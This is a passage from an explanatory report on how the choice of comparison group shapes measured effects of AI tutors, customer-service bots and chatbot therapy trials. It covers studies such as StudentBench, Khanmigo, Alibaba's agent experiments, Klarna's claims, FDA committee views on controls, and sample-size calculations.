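With AI, students attempted fewer questions and spent longer on each, but after a mistake they were more likely to get the next attempt right. A week later, all students took a short test without AI. Among those under the three-in-a-row rule, the AI group scored about three points higher on the question that matched their first exercise, though the difference was only marginally significant. They did no better on the matching question from a topic they hadn't practised. In FutureEd's *From the Field*, lead author Philip Oreopoulos cautiously described hints of "some positive value against no AI at all".

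Three points is small, but students had used the tutor for less than one lesson, and the estimate was about as large as the effect of practising the topic compared with not practising it. For a school that already has maths software, this experiment is more useful than a comparison with no software, because the school would be paying for the difference between the tutor and the software it has.

### StudentBench: human tutors and an hour of unrelated videos

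*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared unsupervised AI tutors with human tutors and with no tutoring. Its 2,383 participants, mostly American students, prepared for the GRE, an admissions exam used by many graduate schools. They took a 27-question test, spent an hour with a tutor or watching educational videos unrelated to the GRE, and took a second test with new questions. The human tutors taught by video call, and the AI tutors, which ran on a range of language models, taught by text.

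The team aimed to show equivalence, which is like non-inferiority except that the difference must stay within a margin in both directions. The margin was 0.25 standard deviations of the improvement between tests, or 4.09 percentage points.

| Comparison, both parts of the exam | Difference in improvement | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI tutors minus human tutors | −0.58 points | −2.18 to 1.03 (90%) |
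| AI tutors minus unrelated videos | 6.15 points | 4.08 to 8.21 (95%) |

The first interval lies within the margin, so the AI tutors and the human tutors were equivalent by the team's standard. Both also did better than the videos, so both were useful.

The margin was wide. Adding the two differences puts human tutors roughly 6.7 points ahead of the videos, so an AI tutor 4 points worse than human tutors would have lost about 60% of that lead and still fallen within the margin. The actual interval is more reassuring, since its lower end corresponds to losing about a third of the lead.

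That interval looks narrow for the number of people involved. The researchers had transcripts of 135 human sessions and 1,971 AI sessions. A cruder calculation with those numbers, which ignores that students shared tutors, gives about −3.0 to 1.8. That is still inside the margin, so the overall conclusion probably holds.

The trial established equivalence for maths but not for the verbal section, where human tutors had the highest average. The combined result is therefore not a reliable guide for a student who needs help with reading and vocabulary.

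The videos were a weak baseline because the students who watched them did no GRE practice during the hour. Someone preparing alone would normally work through practice questions and check the answers, which costs almost nothing and may account for much of the six points. Northcutt and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the AI tutor from the effect of practice. The comparison shows what an hour of AI tutoring adds for someone who would otherwise not study, just as a waitlist comparison shows what a therapy chatbot adds for someone who would otherwise get no treatment.

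The paper claims that one AI tutor, built on the small model Gemma 4 31B, matched human tutors at 1/918 of the cost per point gained. But the team divided the cost of a session by the whole improvement between tests, including what students would have gained anyway. At $75 an hour, $4.81 per point for human tutors implies an improvement of about 15.6 points. If only 6.7 of those points came from the tutor, human tutoring cost about $11 per extra point.

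Gemma's cost per extra point would also rise, from half a cent to perhaps two cents, but Gemma would still be far cheaper. For an individual student, it would be more useful to compare a few cents of AI tutoring with a free book of practice questions, but the trial didn't make that comparison.

### Human tutors with and without AI

Wang and colleagues used a different baseline to test Tutor CoPilot, a tool that suggests replies to human tutors during a session. Their control group was students whose tutors worked without the tool. Oreopoulos and Low report that students whose tutors had it were four percentage points more likely to master a topic. Tutors who used it asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers.

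The trial shows that AI's contribution depends on the human tutors in the control group. The gain was up to nine points for lower-rated tutors, so a company should expect more than the average gain if its tutors are inexperienced and less if they are excellent. Because every student had a tutor, the trial doesn't show whether AI can replace one.

This makes the LearnLM result slightly more impressive, because those tutors left less room for improvement. They were qualified teachers, and 15 of the 17 had taught for at least six years. It also complicates the result, because tutors said in interviews that they had picked up better questions from LearnLM's drafts. If they used those questions when tutoring alone, the human baseline improved during the trial and LearnLM's lead shrank.

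### Ordinary lessons as the baseline

Teachers deciding whether to replace part of a lesson with an AI tutor need to know how the tutor compares with the lesson. Kestin and colleagues (2025) tested this with physics students at Harvard. Each student had two lessons in random order, one in class and one with an AI tutor that the team had built for the course. Students learned about twice as much with the tutor as in class, according to a test straight afterwards.

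The class was a strong baseline because it used active learning, in which students solve and discuss problems instead of listening to a lecture. But unlike students in the class, those using the tutor could go at their own pace and get an answer to every question, as they could with a human tutor. A good scripted lesson that students worked through alone would also have let them set their own pace. So the experiment supports replacing that class with that tutor, but it can't show how much of the benefit required a language model.

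Google's LearnLM team found a smaller but substantial effect in a study of 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone. Teachers in some of the classrooms used Gemini's tutoring mode in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. On a test taken without AI, those classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than classes with standard lessons.

Oreopoulos and Low ran a much longer trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee and found a much smaller effect. In randomly chosen grades, students who were behind in maths practised on Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, during their daily remedial sessions. Over a school year, they gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations more than students in the control grades.

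In 14 of the 18 schools, teachers of the control grades used maths software for at least part of the remedial work, most often an adaptive practice program. Educational software tends to have larger effects where it replaces especially weak teaching, so a comparison with well-equipped remedial classes should produce a smaller gain than a comparison with poorly equipped ones. The two trials also used different tutors and tests, so nobody can say how much of the gap between 0.26 and 0.08 comes from the baseline.

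The control classes can't show what Khanmigo added to Khan Academy, because the program changed both the practice and the tutor. Oreopoulos and Low therefore compared their results with earlier, non-randomised estimates for Khan Academy without AI, and found similar gains per hour of practice. This comparison is indirect and therefore weaker than a direct one, but the usage records also suggest that Khanmigo added little, because students made little use of it. The median student messaged Khanmigo in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake, and most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

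In the LearnLM trial, by contrast, the platform started a conversation after each mistake, so the trial measured the effect of the conversations themselves. The Khanmigo trial measured the effect of giving students the option to have one. A head teacher who reads only about LearnLM's 93% could be very disappointed by a tutor that students have to open themselves by clicking an icon.

### Better practice, same exam

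The strongest warning about AI tutors comes from a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with 839 high-school students in Turkey. Some students practised maths with GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints and withheld answers, and some with only their textbook and notes. Both AI groups solved more practice problems than the control group, and the group with hints solved the most. All the students then took an exam without AI.

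In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) converted the exam results to standard deviations. Students who had practised with ordinary GPT-4 scored 0.19 below the control group, and those with the hint version scored 0.01 below it. During practice, the students using GPT-4 had scored above the control group, presumably because many had let it do the work.

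How good the hint version looks depends on the baseline. It beat ordinary GPT-4 by 0.18 standard deviations, a respectable effect for a change of instructions, but it added nothing over a textbook. The comparison with GPT-4 is relevant if the school's students will use an ordinary chatbot at home whatever teachers say. If they would otherwise use a textbook, these results give the school no reason to buy the tutor.

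A trial at the Technical University of Munich produced a similar split. Bassner and colleagues (2026) gave beginners in programming a 90-minute exercise with ChatGPT, with a tutor called Iris that guided them step by step, or with no AI. Both AI groups did better on the exercise than the control group, but a supervised test without AI showed that neither had learned more. However, the researchers analysed only 275 of the 452 students they had randomly assigned. If the excluded students differed between groups, for instance because struggling students without AI gave up, the trial could have overestimated or underestimated the effects of AI.

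Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023) found the largest gap of this kind in a study of 69 people aged 10 to 17 who were learning to program. The table gives each AI group's lead over a group without AI, in standard deviations.

| Trial and AI version | While using the AI | Later, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey, ordinary GPT-4 | Better | −0.19 |
| Turkey, GPT-4 with hints | Better | −0.01 |
| Munich, ChatGPT | Better | −0.01 |
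| Munich, Iris | Better | −0.07 |
| Young programmers, code generator | +1.67 | −0.05 on an immediate test, +0.41 a week later |

A lead of 1.67 disappeared when the young programmers had to work alone. The difference of +0.41 a week later may reflect a delayed benefit, but with 69 people it could easily be chance.

### What 14 experiments show on average

The wider evidence on whether AI improves what students can do alone is more positive than these trials suggest. Contractor and Reyes collected 14 randomised experiments that compared students with and without AI and then tested them unaided. On average, students who had used AI scored 0.19 standard deviations higher, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.29. That average includes the Turkish and Munich trials.

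Contractor and Reyes deliberately left out comparisons with active alternatives such as human tutors or structured hints. A school with human tutors or a hint system therefore can't use their average to decide whether to switch. The average also excludes LearnLM's British trial and StudentBench's comparison with human tutors, though both results are relevant to that school.

Even "no AI" covers very different conditions. The control group had lecture slides in one experiment, a web browser in another, and the usual bedside teaching for medical interns in a third. The AI conditions varied just as much. In an engineering course, students who followed a structured set of prompts outscored the group with slides by 0.86, while those who used the same assistant as they liked outscored it by 0.09. The average of 0.19 is a reasonable summary of the research so far, but it doesn't reliably predict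 the result in any one course.

In their own experiment, Contractor and Reyes gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. Half could use any AI tool, and the others could use the web but no AI. The AI group scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test immediately afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later, although the later result was only marginally significant. Both groups spent about the same time studying, so study time doesn't explain the difference in scores.

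Supervisors watched the control group to keep students from using AI. More than 80% of students at the college already used it, so a baseline without AI would be hard to find elsewhere there.

### The test can change which option looks best

A test that students take with the AI measures what they and the AI can do together. A retry straight after help measures whether they can finish a problem that someone has just talked them through. A later test without AI is the only one of the three that measures what they have retained. When researchers compare AI with no AI, letting students use the AI during the test almost guarantees that the AI group scores higher, much as a maths test would favour pupils with calculators.

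Comparing two kinds of tutoring doesn't remove the problem. If one tutor gives away more than the other, its students may do better on a retry and worse on an exam. That reversal didn't happen in the LearnLM trial, where LearnLM came first and hints came last on every measure. But a school that saw only the retry results would have thought human tutors were vastly better than hints, and one that saw only the next-topic results might have kept the hints to save money.

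In Contractor and Reyes's AI group, graders rated the essays of students who had ChatGPT write for them 1.50 standard deviations above those of the control group, which had no AI. A week later, when everyone wrote alone, these students' essays were slightly worse than the control group's. Students who had mainly asked for explanations gained little on the first essay, but they kept their lead on the tests a week later. Only about half a dozen students delegated everything, and they chose to work that way, so the result only suggests an effect of delegating. It is consistent with the results from Turkey, where the version that gave answers was assigned at random.

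*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of the research on AI tutors, does not calculate an average effect, partly because the studies used such different comparisons and tests. Omitting the average seems right for anyone choosing a tutor.

Schools use an exam without AI because they want pupils to be able to do the maths themselves, but that isn't always the most relevant test. A company training programmers who will have an AI assistant every day may care more about the code they produce with it, as long as they can still spot its mistakes. The large gains during practice are relevant to that company, but its baseline should be programmers using its current assistant, because hardly anyone there will work without one.

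## How has the baseline shaped findings in customer service?

Companies often report that AI has improved their customer service, but their figures come from four different comparisons.

| Comparison | Question that it answers |
|---|---|
| Human agents with AI suggestions against agents without them | Does the tool help staff? |
| Bot against human agents | Can the bot take over conversations from staff? |
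| Bot against no service at that hour | Is it worth answering customers whom nobody answers now? |
| Generative bot against the scripted bot or menu it replaces | Is the upgrade worth it? |

A company that already runs a scripted bot needs to know how a generative model compares with that bot, but the best-known study tested only whether a model helps staff.

### Human agents with AI suggestions

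Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 support agents at a large American software company. A tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3 read each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. Agents with the tool resolved 15% more problems per hour. Less skilled and less experienced agents improved by about 30%. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

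The company used random assignment only in a seven-week pilot with 50 agents. It then gave the tool to others in stages, mostly between November 2020 and February 2021. The researchers compared each agent's change after getting the tool with the change over the same months among agents who didn't have it. This accounts for lasting differences between agents, but it assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

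The choice of baseline made a big difference even within this one company. In an early version of *Generative AI at Work* (2023), agents with the tool resolved 2.5 chats an hour, 47% more than the 1.7 resolved by agents who never got it. But the agents who got the tool had resolved 2.0 an hour before it arrived, so they improved by only 25%. Adjusting for growing experience and for changes that affected everyone lowered the estimate to about 14%, close to the final figure.

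These findings don't show what happens when a company replaces a scripted bot, because the tool never wrote to customers. Agents decided what to send in both groups, so the baseline was a person working without suggestions. In a large minority of cases, the tool had too little training data to offer a suggestion, and agents answered without one. A bot that serves customers directly would have to answer those messages or pass them to someone.

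Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, report a similar randomized experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba. Customers of its shopping site Taobao first met a chatbot that offered solutions from a fixed list, and reached a human agent only if that failed. Agents with and without AI suggestions therefore both worked on problems the chatbot had not solved. Those with suggestions were faster and got higher ratings, but customers came back with the same problem about as often as before. Among the top fifth of agents, ratings fell and repeat contacts rose. As with the tutors who used Tutor CoPilot, the benefit depends on how good the staff already are.

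### One retail bot against two baselines

Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, tested a generative bot that directly answered questions from shoppers considering a purchase at a large international online shop. In September and October 2023, the bot raised sales by 16.3% compared with a control group.

Customers in the control group also asked for help, but they got an automatic notice that customer service was unavailable. This was the shop's normal practice, because it kept its few human agents for people who had already bought something. The shop can therefore use the 16.3% to decide whether to fill this gap in service. But some of the 16.3% may come from control customers who were annoyed at being refused help and so didn't buy. A shop with no chat button might lose fewer sales than one that offers chat and then turns customers away.

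The researchers recognised this problem and added comparisons with human agents. The averages in the table follow from their published differences and percentages.

| What customers got | Average spending | Share who bought something |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that no service was available | $1.69 | 6.0% |
| Human agents | $1.89 | 7.4% |
| Generative bot | $1.96 | 7.3% |
| Generative bot, with human agents for unresolved questions | $2.11 | 7.8% |

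Against human agents, the bot's lead in sales shrank to 3.7%, with a 95% interval from about −6% to +14%. This estimate is too imprecise to show that the bot sells as well as a person. But human agents clearly persuaded more customers to buy than the notice did, so the bot was being compared with a service that does increase sales.

The bottom row gives the relevant comparison for a shop that plans to keep its human agents. Adding the bot raised sales by 11.5% over human agents alone, although the result was only marginally significant.

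No group got a scripted bot. Shoppers often ask about things like delivery times and current promotions, so a menu of prepared answers might have achieved much of the 16.3% at very little cost.

The same company also had a language model write product descriptions. In the English-language test, sales rose by 6.5% for products whose existing description had fewer than 50 words, but didn't rise for products with longer descriptions. The difference between the two groups was only marginally significant, but it is what one would expect if the model helped mainly by adding missing information.

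### When the rival bot is the easier baseline

Tannenbaum (2026), in *Selling in the Wild*, used several baselines on a much larger scale. Tannenbaum's company makes Javo, a sales bot trained on commercial conversations. Between May and September 2026, the study randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 websites to Javo, no bot, or a bot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in the same chat window. Some sites also had a group with human staff.

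Revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no bot, and 16.9% higher than with the GPT-5.2 bot. These figures imply that revenue per visitor was about 6% lower with the GPT-5.2 bot than with no bot (1.10 ÷ 1.169 = 0.94). The GPT-5.2 bot may have put customers off, or one of the estimates may be wrong. The uncertainty is large enough that the bot may have made no difference to sales. The 16.9% lead is a poor estimate of what Javo would add to a site with no bot, even though a rival bot might seem like the stricter baseline.

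Of the visitors who chatted with Javo, 11.26% bought something or took a similar step, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with human staff. But visitors could see whether they would get a bot or a person before they wrote anything, so different kinds of shoppers may have started chats in the two groups. Tannenbaum acknowledges this problem, which randomly assigning visitors doesn't fix.

### Scripted callers against human debt collectors

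*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI caller with human debt collectors at a Chinese lender. The AI caller is a scripted system from 2018. It sorts what borrowers say into seven categories and answers with prepared lines, in a voice that people easily recognise as synthetic.

The lender randomly assigned some late borrowers to human callers from the second day after the due date, and others to the AI caller for four days and then human callers from the sixth day on. By day 5, the AI had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount than the human callers had. After humans took over, the gap shrank to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 points by day 30, but it barely shrank further over the next 11 months.

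Humans also called nearly once more per day, which partly explains the early gap. But even on the first call that borrowers answered, the share who promised to repay was 21 percentage points lower when the caller was the AI.

Choi and colleagues conclude that persuading people to do something costly may remain a human strength. Their experiment is good evidence about this scripted caller, but it doesn't show how a generative one would do. It does give the lender a rough idea of what an upgrade could be worth. If humans keep taking over on day 6, a generative caller that matched them would recover only about 0.8 points by day 30. A lender that never brought in humans would have more to gain from the upgrade.

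### How a bot can beat humans without being better

Bots and human agents usually get different problems, so their results can differ even when their skill doesn't. Suppose both resolve 90% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones. If a company sends a new bot half of all cases, mostly easy ones, and human agents get a larger share of hard cases, the bot will have the higher resolution rate.

| Invented figures | Easy cases | Hard cases | Resolved |
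|---|---|---|---|
| Humans before the bot, all cases | 60% | 40% | 74% |
| Bot | 80% | 20% | 82% |
| Humans after the bot arrives | 40% | 60% | 66% |

The company could report that its bot beats human agents by 16 points and the old resolution rate by 8. It might also conclude that its human agents have got worse. But customers are as well off as before, because the company still resolves 74% of all cases.

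Something similar happened when the Chinese lender upgraded its AI caller. It ran the old and new versions side by side and assigned cases to them at random. The most successful upgrade raised the amount collected by day 5 by 3 percentage points. On day 6, however, human callers collected 3 points less from the borrowers the better version had called, because the easier ones had already paid. The total was about the same, so looking at only the AI's results or only the human callers' results would have been misleading.

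### Klarna's before-and-after figures

The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in February 2024 that a bot built with OpenAI had handled two thirds of the company's customer service chats in its first month. According to FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, Klarna claimed that customers were as satisfied as with human agents, that repeat inquiries fell by 25%, and that customers resolved their errands in under 2 minutes, "compared to 11 mins previously". It also claimed that the bot was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna expected a $40 million improvement from the bot.

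These figures mix two baselines. The bot's times are compared with past times, and its satisfaction scores with those of human agents. If the bot got the easier two thirds of the chats, as seems likely, it should have been faster and scored higher on satisfaction even if it was no better than a person. Matching the satisfaction scores of agents who deal with the harder third would then be less impressive than it sounds.

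The time a customer spends on a chat also differs from the time an agent spends working on it. The bot had 2.3 million conversations in a month. Handled one after another at 11 minutes each, they would keep about 2,600 full-time agents busy, not 700. Agents may handle several chats at once, as they do at Alibaba, or the 11 minutes may include waiting. Either way, cutting 11 minutes to 2 doesn't mean Klarna saved nine minutes of paid work per chat.

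In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company was hiring human agents again because too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality. The 2024 figures may still have been accurate, since an average satisfaction score can stay steady while service for the hardest problems gets worse, provided there are enough easy ones.

### The same kinds of chats with and without an AI agent

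Alibaba dealt with the problem of case mix in a later experiment, which Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*. In August 2024, the company randomly assigned 647 customer service workers either to supervise a generative AI agent that handled standard problems, stepping in if necessary, or to do all the work themselves. In both groups, Alibaba labelled which chats were suitable for the AI, so the researchers could compare AI and human results on the same kinds of problems.

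On those chats, the AI arrangement was 16.8% faster and customers came back about as often, but their ratings were 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. Ratings for the workers' other chats rose by 0.09 points, apparently because workers could give them more attention. Comparing the AI's chats with other chats by the same workers would have missed that benefit.

Only 5.8% of all chats were suitable for the AI, so the overall effect was small. Across all the chats the workers handled, length fell by 3.2%, with no clear change in ratings or repeat contacts. A company that reported only the 16.8% figure would greatly overstate how much faster its service had become.

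The AI finished 35% of its chats without human help. Wang and colleagues matched these with similar chats handled by people and found that the AI's chats were 64.6% shorter. That probably exaggerates the saving, because the AI was most likely to finish the simplest chats alone. Customers also rated the AI's chats 0.86 points lower. The simplicity of the chats can't easily explain this, since simple problems should get good ratings. The researchers suspect that customers disliked how the AI communicated.

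When the system called in a worker because the customer was frustrated, ratings were 0.93 points lower than in the matched chats and more customers came back. This comparison is less fair to the AI because its chats had all gone badly enough to frustrate the customer, while many of the matched chats had gone well.

### A language model against a scripted service bot

*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing an upgrade from a scripted bot. The researchers' company, T-Tech, trained a language model on records of how its human operators worked. The model opens procedures, fills in forms and writes to customers. A second model scores each important step, and a person takes over when the score is too low.

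T-Tech compared this system with two baselines in separate tests, assigning customers at random.

| Baseline | Customers per group | Operator time per customer, baseline | Operator time, new system | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human operators only | 15,500 | 227 seconds | 139 seconds | 39% |
| Scripted bot, with human operators as backup | 77,000 | 125 seconds | 105 seconds | 16% |

The system saved 88 seconds per customer compared with human operators and 20 seconds compared with the scripted bot. A company that already had a scripted bot and planned its staffing around the larger figure would be badly understaffed. The two results can't be combined to work out how much time the scripted bot saved, because the new system took 139 seconds in one test and 105 in the other, so the customers or their problems must have differed.

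Even the 16% doesn't isolate the effect of generated language, because the new system also operated the company's software, which may have taken up most of the time. In an earlier stage, when operators had to approve each important step, they accepted 85% to 92% of suggestions to click a control, close a chat or transfer it, but only 51% of suggested messages to customers. Some rejections were a matter of taste. The researchers say the largest gains came from routine procedural work.

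Quality doesn't seem to have suffered. Trained evaluators scored chats for correctness without knowing which system had produced them, and their scores showed no significant difference. They scored 400 chats a day for each group. If they did so for all 32 days of the test against the scripted bot, that was probably enough to detect a one-point difference on their 100-point scale. The test supports the upgrade as a way to save operators' time, but it doesn't show whether customers benefited, because Borovkov and colleagues don't report whether customers were more satisfied or came back less often.

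### What each outcome measure can hide

Service companies often measure how many conversations a bot keeps away from human agents, which they call deflection or containment. This measure is easy to count and seems to translate directly into savings, but it includes customers who give up as successes.

T-Tech says that its system fully automated 45% of sessions, but that figure includes sessions in which the customer didn't answer the system in time. Some of these customers had presumably got what they needed, and others had lost patience. If they wrote again later, that counted as a new session. Operator time per customer is a better measure because it includes the work operators do when a customer comes back.

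Other common measures can also improve without better service.

| Measure | How it can improve while customers are no better off |
|---|---|
| Conversations kept from human agents | Customers give up or can't find a way to reach a person |
| Resolution rate | The bot gets easier cases, or closes chats too soon |
| Repeat contact | Customers stop asking, or take their business elsewhere |
| Satisfaction | Unhappy customers don't answer the survey |
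| Cost per conversation | One problem turns into several cheap conversations |

The two Alibaba experiments show why one measure isn't enough. Ratings rose when AI suggested replies to human agents and fell when an AI agent wrote to customers itself, while repeat contacts stayed about the same in both. A company that tracked only repeat contacts would have thought that neither system affected quality, while one that tracked only ratings might have concluded that the AI agent was solving fewer problems. Customers also rated only 17% of the chats in the AI agent experiment.

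Cost depends on the baseline as much as the other measures do. Tannenbaum puts the cost of a conversation at 6 cents with Javo and $3.40 with a human, but a cheaper conversation isn't a saving if it brings in less money. At the Chinese lender, the AI caller was still less profitable than human callers after Choi and colleagues subtracted the humans' salaries, except on small debts, where the two were about equal.

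Conversations that a bot can't finish also cost money, because human agents have to handle them. Suppose a human conversation costs $4, a generative bot costs 10 cents per conversation and resolves 60% of problems, and a scripted bot costs 1 cent per conversation and resolves 50%.

| Invented figures | Bot cost per customer | Human cost per customer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agents only | – | $4.00 | $4.00 |
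| Scripted bot first | $0.01 | $2.00 | $2.01 |
| Generative bot first | $0.10 | $1.60 | $1.70 |

The generative bot saves $2.30 per customer compared with human agents alone, but only 31 cents compared with the scripted bot. If the generative bot costs $300,000 to build and check, a company without a bot recovers that after about 130,000 customers, while a company with the scripted bot needs nearly a million.

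## How should a baseline be chosen and the trial designed?

The best time to choose a baseline is before the trial, by working backwards from the decision that the result will inform:

1. Who will act on the result, and what could they do differently?
2. What will the same people get if the decision-maker turns the new system down?
3. Which baseline comes closest to that?

If a clinic has no existing service, its patients would wait without the model, so the baseline is a waitlist group. Some people in that group will see a doctor or talk to ChatGPT in the meantime, and the researchers should allow this and record it. If the clinic could also afford a scripted app, the trial should include that app too, because the clinic could buy it instead of the model.

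If a firm with a working script didn't adopt the generative model, it would keep using the script. The baseline is therefore the script as the firm would run it next year, including any repairs it already plans.

Suppose a school can afford either human tutors or tutoring software. If it rejects the software, it will hire tutors, so tutors are the baseline. But the same budget might cover tutors for 40 pupils or software for 400. If a tutor adds 0.3 standard deviations per pupil and the software adds 0.05, the tutors will do much better in the trial, yet the software will produce more learning in total (400 × 0.05 = 20, against 40 × 0.3 = 12). The school might still prefer to help the 40 pupils who are furthest behind, but it should know that this means less learning overall.

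A trial needs a sham or another active control if a regulator will use it to decide whether a company may sell the system as a treatment. The regulator can't know what every future patient would otherwise use. It needs to know whether the treatment is safe and whether it does more than any new app would by giving patients hope and attention.

### The NIH panel's advice

*The Selection of Comparators for Randomized Controlled Trials of Health-Related Behavioral Interventions* (Freedland, King and colleagues, 2019) reports the conclusions of an expert panel that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) convened in 2017. The panel's main rule is to choose the baseline that lets researchers answer the trial's main question most clearly. It recommends that they identify this baseline before considering obstacles such as cost or ethics. If they can't overcome an obstacle, the panel would rather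 they change the question than use a baseline that doesn't let them answer it.

The panel distinguishes the questions of whether a treatment works at all, how it compares with a real alternative, and why it works. It warns that a baseline ideal for one question is unlikely to suit the others. Like Michopoulos and colleagues, it accepts weak baselines in early trials, where a strong one could end work on a promising treatment, and recommends stronger ones later.

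This advice is close to the procedure above, but it starts from the researchers' purpose rather than a buyer's decision. A developer whose stated purpose is to show that a chatbot works at all could follow the panel's rule by comparing the chatbot with a waitlist. That trial wouldn't help a clinic decide whether to replace its scripted system. The panel's report isn't official NIH policy, and it predates generative chatbots.

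A scripted predecessor is such a useful baseline partly because it can have both what the panel calls *relevance* and what it calls *resemblance*. Relevance is how closely a baseline matches something people really use, and resemblance is how similar it is to the new treatment. Therapy researchers can rarely get both. In one trial the panel discusses, the control for cognitive behavioural therapy was a course of education about depression, meant to provide the attention without the therapy. Its sessions were 30 minutes shorter, and 73% of people completed at least 12 of them, compared with 87% for therapy, so the control was really a different treatment. A developer can switch off a language model much more cleanly than a therapist can leave out the therapy, and the version without the model may already be in use.

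*Study protocol for a randomized controlled trial of RealConsent2.0* applies the panel's method to an updated online programme that encourages young men to step in as bystanders when alcohol is involved. The researchers want to know whether version 2.0 works and whether it has greater effects than version 1.0. Their attention control, an unrelated online programme, can help answer the first question, but finding out whether the update was worthwhile requires a comparison with version 1.0.

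### What the FDA's advisers said about controls

In November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about generative devices for mental health. Pamela Scott, an FDA assistant director, told the committee that the agency wanted feedback on "what reasonable control arms would be", Law360 reported.

The FDA's briefing paper *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025) says that trials of digital treatments typically use a sham or active control that matches the device in everything except its specific therapeutic element.

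The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) reports that members felt waitlists "may not be ideal" as comparators. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records support for "robust comparators beyond wait-list controls". Neither document specifies which comparators would be robust enough. For devices sold without a prescription, members discussed whether trials should show that a device working alone does as well as one with human involvement. Trials of supervised chatbots usually lack that comparison.

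A matching sham for a generative chatbot is hard to design because nobody knows exactly which part of the chatbot is therapeutic. If the benefit comes from the exercises, a chatbot that makes friendly conversation about films would be a reasonable sham. But if people benefit from putting a worry into words, as the ELIZA trials suggest they might, a sham that lets them do so is itself a treatment. The trial would then understate how much the real chatbot helps someone who would otherwise get no treatment.

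The legal route to market can also set the baseline. A company with a high-risk device has to demonstrate its safety and effectiveness independently, but under the 510(k) route for low- and moderate-risk devices, it has to show that the device is as safe and effective as one already on the market. By November 2025 the FDA had authorised fewer than 20 digital mental health devices, none using AI. If the agency accepted one of these as the reference for a generative device, a non-AI product would become the legal baseline. Diana Zuckerman, head of the health research organisation NCHR, told the committee that this route was inappropriate and that companies should have to run randomised trials.

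The committee only gives advice. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative medical devices, but a summary by the law firm Katten, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, describes it as a framework for dialogue, not draft guidance. Another law firm's analysis, Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), notes that the paper does not make clear how developers should match a device's functions to testing requirements. Comments closed on 19 October, and the agency says it will use them to develop guidance, MedTech Dive reported. For now, companies planning a trial have been clearly warned against using waitlists, but no binding rule specifies what to use instead.

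### What a strong baseline costs

A strong baseline leaves a smaller difference to detect, so the trial needs more people. If each group has *n* people and we measure outcomes in standard deviations, the standard error of the difference between two groups is √(2/*n*). The measured difference is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Chance pushes it below the true difference half the time, so the true difference has to be larger than that. Another 0.84 standard errors gives the trial an 80% chance of a significant result:

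*d* = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/*n*), so *n* = 2 × 2.8² ÷ *d*² ≈ 16 ÷ *d*²

| True difference (*d*) | People per group | Total for two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 128 |
| 0.2 | 400 | 800 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 3,200 |

Halving the difference a trial needs to detect quadruples the number of participants it needs. With about 80 people per group, the Woebot trial could reliably have detected only differences of about 0.45 or more. Sohn and colleagues found a smaller average advantage for depression, 0.31, when they compared chatbots with controls of all kinds. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.31 takes about 170 people per group, or 340 in total, and more than 30 of the 39 trials in their review had fewer.

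Dropouts raise the required sample sizes. If a third of participants don't finish, a trial that needs 400 finishers per group has to recruit 600 per group. Recruiting more people doesn't remove the bias that arises if different kinds of people drop out of the scripted and generative groups. Adjusting for starting scores lowers the required sample sizes. If starting and final scores have a correlation of 0.6, the adjustment removes 36% of the variance (0.6²), and the trial needs 36% fewer people.

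The right *d* for planning is the smallest difference that would change the decision. Suppose a clinic would pay for an upgrade only if it raised scores by at least 1.2 points on a questionnaire with a standard deviation of 6. That is a *d* of 0.2, so the trial needs 400 people per group. If the trial measures a gain of half a point, the 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 1.3. The result isn't significant, but the clinic has learned that the upgrade is at best barely worth the price.

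### A trial with four groups

In the invented trial described at the start, scores fell by 6 points with the generative chatbot, 5.5 with its scripted predecessor, 6.5 with a human therapist and 3 on the waitlist. Comparing each pair of groups answers a different question.

| Comparison (invented figures) | Difference | What it estimates | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative minus script | +0.5 | What the upgrade adds | 2,300 |
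| Generative minus therapist | −0.5 | What patients gain or lose if the chatbot replaces current practice | 900 |
| Generative minus waitlist | +3 | What the chatbot adds for people who would otherwise wait, including hope | 64 |
| Script minus waitlist | +2.5 | Whether the old version was helping | 92 |
| Therapist minus waitlist | +3.5 | Whether current practice was helping | 47 |
| Therapist minus script | +1 | What current practice adds to the old version | 580 |

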